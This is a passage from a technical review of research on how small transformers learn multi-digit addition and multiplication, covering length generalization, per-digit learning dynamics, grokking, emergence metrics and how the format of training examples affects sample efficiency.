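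For *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023), Jelassi, Wu and colleagues trained encoders, the kind of transformer Kruthoff used, on numbers of up to five digits. With absolute position codes, every network got 100% of five-digit sums right, but at most 3.1% of six-digit sums and no ten-digit sums. The researchers padded each number to the longest test length, so the places after the fifth digit held only padding during training. They argue that the networks had to learn the rules of addition separately for every place.

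Carries were not the main obstacle, since the networks also failed on longer numbers when they had to add each column without carrying. In that test they nearly always got the first five digits of the answer right. When the network had to give only the last two digits of the sum, it reached 73% accuracy on ten-digit numbers with absolute position codes, even though those digits stood in positions that had held only padding in training. This result fits the padding explanation less well. Jelassi and colleagues conclude that the changing length of the answer is an important part of the problem.

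Relative position codes, which tell a head how far apart two tokens are, worked much better. The best networks got 99.9% of ten-digit sums and about 98% of 15-digit sums right, but only about 20% of 20-digit sums. The padding probably helped, because it kept the matching digits of two equally long numbers a fixed distance apart whatever their length. The results also varied between networks. One got 97% of 15-digit sums right, but a larger version of it got only 47%.

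### Position codes that follow the columns

In 2024, two groups designed position codes that mark each digit's column. In *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, McLeish, Bansal and colleagues gave each digit a code, called an Abacus Embedding, for its position counted from the start of its number. They wrote all numbers with the units digit first, so digits in the same column get the same code, and an attention head can find matching digits by looking for equal codes.

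If the count of digit places always started at 1, training on short numbers would leave the codes for high places untrained. During training, the program therefore starts the count at a random value from 1 to 100. A three-digit number might get the codes 57, 58 and 59, with the same shift for the other number and the answer. In tests, the count always starts at 1.

McLeish and colleagues trained 16-layer networks on 20 million sums of numbers of up to 20 digits, using one graphics processor for a day. The networks reached up to 99% accuracy on 100-digit sums and could add 120-digit numbers, six times the training length. McLeish and colleagues report that the previous best method reached 2.5 times the training length, and that networks using it ranged from near-perfect accuracy on 100-digit sums to 0% on 90-digit sums, depending on the random seed.

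Two changes to the network, used together, raised accuracy on longer numbers (up to 100 digits) from 92.9% to 99.1%. One adds a copy of the input to every layer, and the other applies the same layers repeatedly.

The sixfold figure may partly reflect the range of the random shift. Because the codes start at 100 or lower and the numbers have at most 20 digits, training never uses a code above about 120. McLeish and colleagues acknowledge that their codes cannot work beyond the trained range, but note that a wider range of shifts would extend it.

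Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Position Coupling*, replaced the usual position codes with labels shared by all digits in the same column. In their format, 653 + 49 = 702 becomes 653+049=2070, with 49 and the answer padded with zeros and the answer written units first. The units digits 3, 9 and 2 might all get the label 8, and the tens digits 5, 4 and 0 the label 7. During training, the labels start at a random number. They trained one-layer networks with four heads, eight times for each setting, and counted a length as reached if the median accuracy was above 95%.

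| Longest numbers in training | Longest length reached |
|---|---|
| 10 digits | 70 digits |
| 20 digits | 135 digits |
| 30 digits | 200 digits |
| 40 digits | 200 digits |

The last two figures are only lower limits, because 200 digits was the longest Cho and colleagues tested in this series. For comparison, they tried index hints, an older method that writes a letter before every digit to mark its column, as in a0b6c5d3. Networks with index hints reached no more than 50 digits after training on 30, and failed completely at 70 digits and above. Cho and colleagues wrote their own version of the older method because its code was not available.

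They also proved that a transformer with one layer, two heads and column labels can add numbers of up to $2^{\lfloor (d-17)/2 \rfloor} - 2$ digits, where $d$ is the number of entries in each token's vector, so 37 entries are enough for 1,022 digits. In their construction, as in Ganesan's five-parameter adder, one head handles the current column's digits and the other handles the carry from the next lower column. When they trained a network of this shape on sums of up to five digits, its two heads attended to the same tokens as in the construction. This is evidence that the trained network uses the same method, but they did not test this causally by ablating or patching the heads.

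A one-layer transformer needs position information to add numbers. Cho and colleagues prove that, without it, the model must give the same first answer digit to any two questions that contain the same tokens in a different order and end with the same token. For example, it cannot distinguish 12+34= from 21+43=, although the sums are 46 and 64. This limits its accuracy on five-digit addition to 0.13%.

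### A few long examples for multiplication

Relative position codes did not make networks reliable at multiplying numbers longer than those in training. Jelassi and colleagues trained networks to multiply five-digit numbers by three-digit numbers, and none of the position codes they tried produced a correct product when the first number had six digits. When the second number had one or two digits, at most 17% of products were correct for six-digit first numbers, and none were for seven-digit ones.

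Train set priming adds a few long products to the training data. Replacing 50 of the 5,000 training examples with products of 35-digit and three-digit numbers brought accuracy close to 100% on both short and long products. The method failed with fewer than 25 long examples. Fine-tuning a network on long products alone, after training it on short ones, took 1,000 long examples and made it forget the short products.

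The networks trained on many more long products than the figure of 50 suggests. The program fixes only the first number of each example and apparently draws a new second number each time. Training went through the 50 long examples 1,500 times, so each network probably trained on 75,000 long products, tens of thousands of them different.

The networks learned only the lengths they had seen. With 35-digit examples added to the training data, they could multiply 35-digit numbers but not numbers of any length between five and 35. When the added examples covered only even lengths, the networks learned only even lengths. They needed 500 examples spread over all lengths from six to 35 to exceed 95% accuracy on each. The method teaches new lengths with few examples, but it is not length generalization in the strict sense, because every length had to appear in the training data.

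### Training on the network's own answers

Since 2025, several researchers have kept the standard transformer and changed its training data. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) relied on a network's ability to often handle numbers slightly longer than those it trained on. They trained a six-layer network without position codes on sums of up to 16 digits, written units first. The network then answered 50,000 questions with 17-digit numbers, and the researchers added these questions and answers to the training data. After 1,500 more training steps, the network answered 18-digit questions, and the process continued with one more digit each round. The network reached near-perfect accuracy at 100 digits, although it had produced all the training answers for numbers longer than 16 digits itself.

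By then, the network had trained on numbers of almost every length up to 100. In each round, it generalized to numbers one digit longer, but after more rounds it was over 99% accurate on numbers several digits longer than those in its training data.

Wrong answers can enter the training data and cause more errors in the next round, which Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues call an error avalanche. In sums written highest digit first, it destroyed accuracy after a few rounds. Many of the wrong answers were too short, so the researchers discarded answers that were more than a set number of digits shorter than the longest in the same batch. With this filter, networks that had started with ten-digit numbers kept more than 98% accuracy up to 70 digits. Neither this filter nor the vote described below compares an answer with the true one, so some wrong answers remain. When the researchers deliberately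 added errors, the networks tolerated them up to a threshold, which was higher after 20 rounds than after five.

For multiplication, the network trained on products of up to five digits by five digits and wrote out intermediate steps before each answer. Without a filter, its accuracy on six-by-six products was only 13.7% after seven rounds. Five networks were then trained from different random seeds, and an answer was kept only if at least four of them agreed on it. Networks that make different mistakes rarely agree on a wrong answer. On five-by-six products, single networks averaged 31% accuracy, but 93.3% of the answers that passed the vote were right. With both the vote and the length filter, the networks reached near-perfect accuracy on nine-by-nine products after 31 rounds.

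A faster schedule reached ten-by-ten-digit multiplication in 19 rounds instead of 41. However, it chose which lengths to add next based on accuracy on the test questions, which can't be measured from the network's own answers alone.

Training a network on its own answers to slightly longer problems does not work for multiplication unless the training examples include written steps. A network trained only on problems and final answers does so badly on these longer problems that its answers are not useful as training data.

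### Help from related tasks

Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation by Association*, trained six-layer transformers to add numbers of up to 16 digits and to do two easier tasks on numbers of up to 32 digits: adding each column without carrying, and marking the columns that receive a carry. For 555 + 448, the answers to these tasks are 0993 and 1110, and adding them column by column, again without carrying, gives 1003. The networks saw all numbers with the units digit first. Networks trained only on addition could not add numbers much longer than 16 digits, but the best networks trained on all three tasks could add numbers of up to about 32 digits. Training on subtraction of 32-digit numbers alongside addition had a similar effect.

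Addition did not improve when the second task was to copy the first of two long numbers, so long inputs alone are not enough. Unlike the other tasks, copying does not require the network to match digits between two numbers. The result therefore fits the view that finding the matching digits is the main difficulty, but does not prove it, since copying also differs from addition in other ways.

The effect was unreliable across the five random seeds Cai and colleagues used, and some networks improved far less than others. Accuracy on sums of 17 to 32 digits also rose and fell during training, and it stayed low beyond 32 digits. When they compared networks at different points in training, those that were better at adding longer numbers also tended to use the same attention heads for both tasks. They did not test whether sharing heads causes the improvement.

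### A local rule that runs until it is finished

*On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks*, by Wei (2026), goes much further, using a neural cellular automaton like the one in the eight-bit tests described earlier instead of a transformer. The network has 99 trained parameters and one cell for each column of a binary sum. In each step, a cell reads only its own state and those of its neighbours. The program stops when no cell changes.

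Wei trained the network on 16-bit numbers for about 24 seconds and reports that it got every sum right at all lengths tested, up to a million bits. The number of steps depends on how far a carry has to travel.

| Length in bits | Steps for random sums | Steps for 11…1 + 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 9 | 17 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 1,025 |
| 1,000,000 | 22 | 1,000,001 |

In the sum 11…1 + 1, a carry starts in the lowest column and passes through all the others, one per step. In random binary sums, half of the columns pass on an incoming carry, so the longest run of such columns among a million is only about 20, which explains the 22 steps.

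The comparison with transformers is uneven because Wei trained the network on the correct result of single steps. Its training data therefore contained the rule for moving a carry, which a transformer trained on questions and answers has to find itself. Wei also does not report how many random sums each score is based on, and the worst case is one particular sum at each length.

Wei argues that carrying is a sequential process and that transformers fail because they try to do it in a fixed number of layers. But the addition circuits described earlier do carry in a fixed number of layers, and a transformer that writes the units digit first doesn't have to. Wei also claims that improved position codes and similar changes extended transformers only to two or three times the training length, but results from 2024 reached six times.

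### What success and failure on longer numbers show

A network that adds numbers six times as long as any in training has not stored the answers, and its method doesn't depend on the total length. This result proves less about the algorithm than it may seem to, because the column labels already mark which digits belong together, and the network only has to learn what to do with them. The random shifts also mean that the network has trained on every label in the test. It could in principle have learned a separate rule for each label, and a test on 200 digits would not reveal this.

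Random sums rarely test long cascades, even at 100 digits, because a carry crosses four or more propagating columns in only about 0.4% of them. Yet carries do seem to cause some errors. Jelassi and colleagues found that almost all of one network's errors on 20-digit sums occurred when there were at least three carries, two of them in neighbouring columns. Tests on longer numbers therefore need the same selected carry patterns as tests on short numbers.

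Failure on longer numbers is even harder to interpret, because a network can have a correct procedure for its columns and still fail when its position codes no longer lead its heads to the right digits. This happened in the networks with absolute codes that still got the first five digits right. Similarly, the evidence for labels and carries in adders for up to 13 digits does not depend on whether those networks can add 14-digit numbers. Wei does not allow for a correct procedure that fails at greater lengths, and takes any accuracy below 100% as proof that a network has not learned the rule at all.

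Networks that learned to multiply numbers of even lengths up to 35 failed on the odd lengths in between. Untrained positions cannot explain this failure, because the networks had seen digits at every position they needed, so they must have learned something specific to each length.

### How far multiplication lags behind

| Method | Addition: from training length to length reached | Multiplication |
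|---|---|---|
| Relative position codes (Jelassi and colleagues) | 5 to 15 digits | 0% at 6 × 3 digits after training on 5 × 3 |
| A few long examples (Jelassi and colleagues) | not needed for their addition tests | 35 × 3 digits, but only at lengths in the data |
| Place within each number (McLeish and colleagues) | 20 to 120 digits | near-perfect up to 15 × 15 digits, the training range |
| Shared column labels (Cho and colleagues) | 30 to 200 digits | extends beyond 40 digits if the second number has two |
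| The network's own answers (Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues) | 16 to 100 digits, units first | 5 × 5 to 9 × 9 digits, with written steps |
| Related tasks (Cai and colleagues) | 16 to about 32 digits, in the best runs | not tested |
| Local rule (Wei) | 16 to 1,000,000 bits | not tested |

Within the training range, McLeish and colleagues' networks computed 15-digit products without writing out intermediate steps, which is remarkable in itself. The networks apply the same four layers four times, and the researchers used eight times as much computation as for addition.

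Multiplication by a short number is the closest case to addition. Cho and colleagues trained transformers to multiply numbers of up to 40 digits by two-digit numbers. One-layer networks could not learn even the training lengths, but networks with two or more layers also handled longer first numbers. The researchers proved that two layers with ten heads are enough for very long first numbers. They left products in which both numbers grow to later work, and state that a follow-up in the same year extended the method to this case.

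The column rule explains the difference. If the second number always has two digits, a column never contains more than two partial products, and the carry never exceeds 17, however long the first number is. The network needs the same small calculation in every column, as in addition. If both numbers get longer, the middle columns have more partial products and larger carries. A network that has learned every column of the shorter products has therefore never had to compute the middle column of the longer ones.

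## Learning curves for each digit

Measurements taken during training can reveal the order in which a network learned the parts of a task. In 2022, Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum plotted the training loss for five-digit addition separately for each answer digit and found that each digit's loss had its own sudden drop. They also speculated that the smooth loss curves of larger networks are averages over many such small drops. Quirke and Barez, who followed up on the per-digit drops, point out that Nanda and Lieberum did not explain the circuits behind the curves.

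Averaging the loss over all answer digits can hide sudden drops in the loss on individual digits. The sum of two five-digit numbers has six answer digits after padding, and the training loss is the average over them. A network that has learned only how often each digit occurs has a loss of ln 2 = 0.69 on the leading digit, which is 0 or 1, and ln 10 = 2.30 on each of the other five, so its average loss is 2.03. Learning one of those five digits perfectly lowers the average by 2.30/6 = 0.38, a visible step. In a 41-digit answer, the same improvement lowers the average by only 0.06. If several digits improve at overlapping times, the average curve looks smooth even though the network learned each digit abruptly.

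### Base sums before carries

Quirke and Barez expected their one-layer adder to learn base sums first, because computing them would remove about half of the loss, and carry cascades last, because handling them would remove only about 5%. A network also can't add a carry correctly to a base sum that it gets wrong, so it has to learn some sub-tasks before others.

To check this, they sorted the questions into those that need only base sums, those that also use a carry, and those in which a carry passes through a 9. For the tens, hundreds and thousands digits, training went through three phases. At first, the loss was equally high on base-sum and carry questions. Then both losses fell quickly, with base sums ahead of carries. Finally, both declined slowly. The leading 0 or 1 improved much faster than the other digits, and the digit next to it had a lower loss from the start. The lower starting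 loss also appeared with other random seeds and with 10- and 15-digit numbers.

The loss on questions with a carry through a 9 was much noisier. Quirke and Barez attribute this to the network's failure on longer cascades. Small samples probably added to the noise, since these questions made up only 6% of the training mix, or about four in each batch of 64.

The mix also makes the order harder to interpret. Base-sum questions made up 61% of it and carry questions 33%, so the curves don't show whether the network learned base sums first because they were more common or because it had to finish them before starting on carries.

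At the end of training, the tens digit accounted for almost four-fifths of the remaining loss. The loss was 0.008 for the hundreds, 0.003 for the thousands, and lower still for the two highest answer digits. The units digit, which receives no carry, had a loss of only 0.001. The average over all digits hides these differences.

### Highest digit first

Zhao and colleagues found a similar order in a harder task, adding four numbers from 0 to 999, as in 349 + 102 + 382 + 907 = 1740. They trained their standard six-layer network on a million such sums in batches of 512 and tracked how often it got each answer digit wrong. With plain answers, it learned the thousands digit first, then the hundreds, the tens after about 25,000 steps and the units after about 40,000.

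To test whether this order comes from the way the network writes the answer, the researchers also trained a network on reversed answers, in which 1740 becomes 0471. This network writes the units digit first, which depends on only four input digits and no carry. It still learned the thousands digit first and the units digit last. The drops were sharper and learning took longer than with plain answers, although Lee and colleagues found that reversed answers reduce the number of examples a network needs for addition.

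The order also held when Zhao and colleagues scrambled the answer digits in two other ways, reversed the digits of the input numbers, used only two numbers, or changed the random seed. Networks with 20 million and 100 million parameters learned in the same order but needed more steps. So did Pythia-1B, a pretrained language model that got none of these sums right before they fine-tuned it.

The exceptions mostly concern the units digit. With two kinds of relative position codes, the network learned the other three digits from the highest down but had not learned the units after more than two million steps. A variant whose heads can read the question in both directions learned the higher digits first, but later got the units right more often than the tens. Writing out the sum of each column before the answer in the training examples cut the training time from about 60,000 steps to 1,000. The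 network still learned the thousands digit first, but it learned the other three at almost the same time.

When multiplying by a single digit, the network learned the digits in a different order. With first numbers of up to 40 digits, it learned the product's digits from the highest down, except that it also learned the units digit early. It learned the digits in between last. The middle digits are also the hardest when both numbers have four digits.

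### Which input digits are informative

Zhao and colleagues explain the highest-first order by how much a single input digit reveals about an answer digit. They measure this by mutual information,

$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y) \log \dfrac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$,

which is zero if $X$ and $Y$ are independent and larger the more one of them narrows down the other.

In a sum of four random three-digit numbers, the thousands digit of the answer depends noticeably on the hundreds digit of each number. If the first number's hundreds digit is 0, the thousands digit of the answer is 0 in about 14% of sums, but if it is 9, this happens in about one sum in 23,000. A network can therefore lower its loss by learning this connection alone.

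No single input digit helps predict the lower answer digits. Suppose the first number has a 7 in the tens column. The other three tens digits are random, so the last digit of the column's total is equally likely to be any digit from 0 to 9, just as it would be if the 7 were a 2. The mutual information between the first number's tens digit and the answer's tens digit is therefore zero. Knowing three of the four digits doesn't help either, because the fourth still makes all ten results equally likely. The answer digit depends on all four together, along with any incoming carry, so learning only part of the pattern doesn't improve the network's predictions.

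Zhao and colleagues prove that a single input digit becomes informative about the answer digit once the carry out of the column is known. For example, if the tens column produces no carry, its total is at most 9. If the first number's tens digit is 9, the other tens digits and the incoming carry must then all be 0, so the answer digit is 9.

This suggests how learning could spread from the higher digits to the lower ones. The carry out of the hundreds column is the thousands digit of the answer, so a network that has learned to predict the thousands digit has what it needs to learn the hundreds digit. Getting the hundreds digit right requires the carry from the tens column, which makes the tens digits informative. The same step then leads from the tens to the units. Zhao and colleagues conclude that training first fits the correlations that are easiest to find, and that what the network learns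 from them makes further correlations available.

Except in the top position, the answer digits alone are not enough to determine the missing carry. For example, knowing the answer's hundreds digit doesn't make the input tens digits informative, because that digit combines the carry from the tens with the random sum of the hundreds column. The network has to work out the carry from the answer digit and the input digits in the same column.

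Besides the hundreds digits, the tens and units digits of the inputs are slightly informative at the start. The proof shows that these lower digits have some mutual information with the thousands digit of the answer. If the first number's tens digit is 0 instead of 9, the chance that the thousands digit is 0 rises only from about 3.5% to about 5%.

To connect the theory with training, Zhao and colleagues computed the mutual information between the input digits and the network's predictions. For each answer digit, it rose to its value in the data as the loss dropped. This is weak evidence for their explanation, because any network that predicts a digit correctly must reproduce the mutual information in the data, regardless of why it learned that digit when it did.

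They also treated each answer as a whole number, subtracted the network's prediction from the true sum, and plotted the differences at three stages of training on reversed answers. The plot spans −800 to 800 between 1,000 and 1,800 steps, −100 to 100 at around 10,000 steps, and −20 to 20 at around 62,000 steps. At each stage, the errors roughly followed a bell curve around zero.

A second possible reason for this order is that the network estimates the whole total more and more precisely, somewhat like the double-precision adder. Such a network would get the highest digits right first without representing any carries. Zhao and colleagues did not examine the networks' internal workings, so we can't tell from their curves whether the networks' estimates became more precise or the networks learned carries one column at a time.

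### Training without the highest digit

Changing the training signal tests the explanation more directly. Zhao and colleagues replaced the thousands digit of every training answer with a random digit from 0 to 3, leaving the other digits correct. If the network needs what it learns from the thousands digit to learn the lower digits, it should fail to learn them. The researchers ran similar tests on other digits. As a control, they also kept all the answers correct but left one digit out of the loss, so that random answers could not disturb the training.

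| Change in training | Answer format | What happened to the lower digits |
|---|---|---|
| Random thousands digit | reversed | errors near 90%, no better than chance |
| Random thousands digit | plain | no better than chance |
| No loss on the thousands digit | reversed | errors near 90% through 800,000 steps |
| Random hundreds digit | reversed | tens errors stayed above 20%, units not learned |
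| No loss on the hundreds digit | reversed | tens and units errors near 90% |
| Random hundreds digit | plain | tens and units learned, about five times more slowly |
| Random tens digit | reversed | units learned |

The first three rows are strong evidence that this network needs the thousands digit to start learning. The units digit was always correct in the training data, and the four digits that determine it were in the input, yet the network did no better than guessing. In the reversed format, the random digit comes after the other answer digits, so it was not in the network's input when the network predicted them.

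The last two rows do not fit a strict version of the account, in which the network can learn each digit only after the one directly above it. The network learned the units even when the tens digit was random. With plain answers, it learned the tens after about 125,000 steps and the units after about 200,000, even when the hundreds digit was random. A digit further up may supply a weaker form of the same signal. A carry from the units sometimes passes through the tens and changes the hundreds digit, so the network could learn something about that carry from the hundreds digit. This would also explain why removing the thousands digit does the most damage, since it is the only digit that a single input digit helps to predict from the start.

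Two-number addition may depend less on such a start. The units digit of the answer depends on only two digits, so the network has 100 combinations to learn, compared with 10,000 when adding four numbers. This may be why Quirke and Barez's network had little trouble with the units digit. Zhao and colleagues found that digits were learned from highest to lowest with two numbers too, but they report these random-digit tests only for four numbers.

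### From separate drops to one jump

Exact-match accuracy can make gradual learning look abrupt, because an answer with one wrong digit counts as wrong. The answer to a ten-digit sum has eleven digits. If errors are independent, a network that gets each digit right 50% of the time gets one sum in 2,000 right. At 90% per digit, it gets $0.9^{11}$ = 31% of the sums right, and at 99% per digit, it gets 90% of them right.

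In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo used this effect to question reports that some abilities, called emergent, appear suddenly once language models reach a certain size. They argued that many of these jumps come from the choice of metric. If the chance of getting each token right improves smoothly with size, exact-match accuracy can still stay near zero over a wide range of sizes and then rise sharply. When they rescored GPT-3 models' answers to arithmetic questions with a measure that gives partial credit, the jumps turned into gradual improvement.

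The effect is even sharper when a network learns the digits one after another. For example, a network might learn the four digits of a sum from the highest down and guess at those it hasn't learned.

| Digits learned | Average loss | Digit accuracy | Exact-match accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands | 1.73 | 33% | 0.1% |
| Thousands and hundreds | 1.15 | 55% | 1% |
| Thousands, hundreds and tens | 0.58 | 78% | 10% |
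| All four | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The loss falls by the same amount each time the model learns a digit, but 90 of the 100 percentage points in exact-match accuracy come with the last digit it learns. That score therefore barely changes for most of the training and then jumps. The errors here are also far from independent. If they were independent, 78% digit accuracy would give about 36% correct answers instead of 10%.

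The metric argument therefore explains much of the jump in exact-match accuracy, but not the drops in each digit's own loss. This loss falls when the probability of the correct digit rises from 0.1 to 0.3, even if the network would still write the wrong digit, so a steep fall is a real change in the network's predictions. In Zarechnev's small adders, the long plateau with hardly any complete sums fits the metric argument, because even 70% accuracy per digit gets only about 2% of eleven-digit answers entirely correct. But the sudden jump to over 90% correct answers requires about 99% accuracy per digit, so the individual digits must also have improved quickly.

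These results do not contradict Schaeffer and his co-authors, whose argument was about how models improve with size, not how they improve during training. The drops may also have gradual causes. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues argue that seemingly sudden changes can result from gradual progress in a network's components, which researchers can measure once they know what those components do. A digit's loss could fall abruptly because several parts of a circuit improved slowly but only became useful together.

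### Thresholds in the number of examples

Lee and colleagues trained separate networks on addition datasets of different sizes and found that accuracy rose sharply once the dataset passed a certain size. They explained this by comparing addition with matrix completion, the problem of filling in a table's missing entries from a few known ones.

An addition table has a row for every first number and a column for every second number, and each entry is their sum. The row for 7 is 7 times a row of 1s, plus the row 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. Every other row combines the same two rows, with its own number in place of 7, so the table has rank 2. Such a table contains far less information than its size suggests. For example, from 12 + 34 = 46, 12 + 57 = 69 and 20 + 34 = 54, one can work out that 20 + 57 = 69 + 54 − 46 = 77 without adding 20 and 57 directly.

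Most of the table becomes determined over a fairly narrow range in the number of known entries, because a row or table column without any known entry can't be filled in. For two-digit addition, the table has 100 rows and 100 columns. With 200 random examples, about 27 of these 200 rows and columns are empty on average. With 500 examples, only about one is, and with 800 probably none are.

For longer numbers, matrix completion can't be the whole explanation. The table for ten-digit addition has ten billion rows, and matrix completion needs at least one known entry in each. Quirke and colleagues trained their ten-digit adder on only a few million questions, so both numbers in almost every test question were new to it, but it was still almost always right. It must have used the digits inside each number, which matrix completion ignores. Lee and colleagues noticed a similar difference, since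 their networks could add numbers held out of the training data. The comparison with matrix completion explains why a sharp threshold is not surprising, but not how the networks add.

### Delayed generalization

The term "grokking" originally described a network that gets every question in a fixed training set right, and only much later gets new questions right. The sudden drops described above are different, because they also occur in networks that receive fresh questions at every step and so have no fixed set to memorize.

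In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found no such delay when they trained transformers with about 300 million parameters to add numbers of one to nine digits. Accuracy rose smoothly to nearly 100% on both training and test questions with either of two optimizers. When the numbers had at most three digits, the outcome depended on the optimizer and the random seed. With one optimizer, a network got every training question right early on, but its test accuracy jumped much later. The same setup with another seed never did better than guessing on test questions.

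These networks read up to three digits as one token, so in the shorter task each number is a single token and the input doesn't separate its digits. Fu and colleagues attribute the difference in what the networks learn to this tokenization. Numbers with up to nine digits can take several tokens, so the network has to add modulo 1,000 at each token and pass on carries. But the shorter task also has only about 500,000 different questions, which the networks went through roughly a thousand times, so they had much more opportunity to memorize answers. The smooth curve for longer numbers doesn't rule out separate drops, since it combines questions of nine different lengths and answers with several digits per token.

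In *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026) studied how the number of different training examples affects the delay between fitting the training set and getting new examples right. Her networks computed one step of the Collatz map, which replaces an even number $n$ with $n/2$ and an odd one with $3n+1$. They read and wrote numbers in a fixed base, such as 6 or 8. In the main experiments, all the training sets came from the numbers up to 200,000, and every network in these two bases fitted its training set within 1,500 steps. When the training set had enough different numbers, accuracy on new numbers rose at about the same time, but with fewer it lagged by tens of thousands of steps or never reached 90%. The boundary was about 500 numbers in base 6 and between 4,000 and 8,000 in base 8.

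She had predicted this difference from the carries. When $3n+1$ is computed from the units upwards, each digit $d$ receives a carry $c$ of 0, 1 or 2 and passes on $\lfloor (3d+c)/b \rfloor$, where $b$ is the base. In base 6, $3d$ is a multiple of 3, so adding at most 2 never brings it to the next multiple of 6, and the carry out depends only on $d$. The same is true in every base divisible by 3. In base 8, the digit 5 gives $3d = 15$, so it passes on 1 if it receives 0 and 2 if it receives 1. Such a digit can pass on a change from the columns below it, as a propagating column does in addition.

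| Base | Digits needed to write 200,000 | Can the carry out depend on the carry in? | Training numbers needed for 90% accuracy (two seeds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7 | no | 417 and 402 |
| 12 | 5 | no | 1,764 and 1,638 |
| 24 | 4 | no | 2,047 and 2,003 |
| 16 | 5 | yes | 5,115 and 5,812 |
| 8 | 6 | yes | 5,934 and 6,523 |
| 2 | 18 | yes | 7,451 and 7,207 |

Shorter inputs don't explain the order, because base 6 needs the least data but has longer inputs than base 8. Gomezjurado Gonzalez had planned this comparison before training, which makes it stronger evidence than a pattern found afterwards. When she replaced $3n+1$ with $5n+1$, the easy bases became those divisible by 5, and bases 6 and 12 became about as hard as 8 and 16. Base 6 was therefore easy because of how its carries behave in the $3n+1$ calculation, not because of the base itself. In bases 8 and 16, networks trained on slightly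 too little data also made more errors on odd numbers with longer runs of digits that pass on a carry.

Carries don't explain all the differences. Base 6 needs about a quarter as much data as base 12, although neither has digits that relay a carry. Gomezjurado Gonzalez noticed only afterwards that a larger base has more digit symbols, so a small training set has more patterns to cover.

The long training during a delay produces a useful encoder, the part of the network that reads the input. She took the encoder from a base-8 network that had trained on a small dataset until it generalized, and froze its weights. A new decoder, the part that writes the answer, then reached 96% accuracy after training on only 1,000 numbers. With a frozen encoder that had random weights, the decoder reached 27%.

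Adding two numbers can produce carry cascades in any base $b$. A column passes on an incoming carry if its digits sum to $b-1$, which happens with probability $1/b$ for random digits. A larger base makes cascades rarer, but the network then has to learn the sums of $b^2$ digit pairs.

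## Controlled comparisons of how addition problems are written

The number of examples a network needs also depends on how the examples are written. To measure this, researchers keep the network and training procedure fixed and change only the text, for example by reversing the digits of the answer or writing out the intermediate steps. If the network learns from 1,000 examples in one format but fails with 10,000 in another, the difference is due to the format.

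### Notation for numbers

Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021), in *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks*, compared several ways of writing the same digits. They used a 220-million-parameter version of T5, a language model already trained on large amounts of ordinary text. For each notation, they trained it further on five different sets of 1,000 sums and averaged the results.

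| Notation | How 832 is written | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 832 | 0% from five digits upwards |
| Spaces | 8 3 2 | falls to 0% at 15 digits |
| Underscores | 8_3_2 | falls to 0% at 15 digits |
| Fixed width | 0 8 3 2 | about 20% at 15 digits |
| Words | eight hundred thirty-two | 40–60% from five to 15 digits, fails from 20 |
| Place markers | 8 10e2 3 10e1 2 10e0 | close to 100% up to 15 digits |

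In the ordinary notation, T5 might split 132 into the tokens 1 and 32 but 232 into 23 and 2, so a token sometimes stands for one digit and sometimes for two. Putting spaces between the digits gives each digit its own token, but to find a digit's column, the network still has to count the digits to its right. Place markers next to each digit show its column, and with them the model learned to add and subtract numbers of up to 60 digits.

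With enough training examples, every notation reached at least 97%. The choice of notation therefore mattered mainly when examples were scarce.

Shen, Bubeck and colleagues (2023), in *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic*, also traced failures on longer numbers to how networks use position. They tried both changing the position codes and rewriting the problem so that the standard codes work better.

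### One sum in four formats

Lee and colleagues started from random weights, so nothing their networks had learned from ordinary text could help or interfere. They compared four ways of writing a sum. These are the four versions of 555 + 448:

```
Plain                 555+448=1003

Reversed              $555+448=3001$

Short scratchpad      555+448
                      A->3 , C->1
                      A->0 , C->1
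                      A->0 , C->1
                      1003

Detailed scratchpad   555+448
                      (5,5,5) has 3 digits.
                      (4,4,8) has 3 digits.
                      (5,5,5) + (4,4,8) , A=() , C=0 , 5+8+0=13 , A->3 , C->1
                      (5,5) + (4,4) , A=(3) , C=1 , 5+4+1=10 , A->0 , C->1
                      (5) + (4) , A=(0,3) , C=1 , 5+4+1=10 , A->0 , C->1
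                      () + () , A=(0,0,3) , C=1 , END
                      1 0 0 3
```

A stands for the answer digits and C for the carry. The original layout puts square brackets around the lists of digits, and its detailed version puts a pair of tags around the working.

Each format removes some of the work that the plain one requires. With reversed answers, the network no longer has to resolve all the carries before writing its first digit, but it still has to infer each one. The short scratchpad includes each carry, so at the hundreds column the network can read it from the line above, but it still has to find the two hundreds digits in the question.

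The detailed scratchpad also aligns the digits this way. Each line repeats only the remaining digits, so the pair to add is always at the end of the two lists. The network copies the pair and the carry into a small sum such as 5+4+1=10, and the answer digit and next carry follow from the few tokens before them. Almost every token is therefore either a copy or the result of adding two digits and a carry.

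A detailed scratchpad works only if its steps are simple. Lee and colleagues wrote two for subtraction. One subtracts column by column and corrects a negative result at the end. The other first states which number is larger, as in 128<367, and swaps them if necessary. The second did considerably worse, mostly because the network got the comparison wrong, while its column steps were right. The comparison can depend on any digit of either number, so it is not a local step.

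### Examples and tokens

The main experiments used numbers of up to three digits. The table shows how many training examples the network needed to get essentially every test sum right.

| Format | Examples needed | Tokens per example | Tokens in all the examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | not reached with 10,000 (about 87% right) | 13 | more than 130,000 |
| Reversed | about 2,500, or over 4,000 | 15 | about 37,500, or over 60,000 |
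| Short scratchpad | 2,000 | 64 | 128,000 |
| Detailed scratchpad | 1,000 | 281 | 281,000 |

Lee and colleagues give two figures for the reversed format in the same paper. They put the jump in accuracy at around 2,500 examples, but elsewhere write that the format needs more than twice the 2,000 examples that the short scratchpad needs. By either figure, the reversed format needs the fewest training tokens. The detailed scratchpad needs the fewest examples but the most tokens. Generating each answer also takes more computation, because the network writes 258 tokens, compared with six for a reversed answer.

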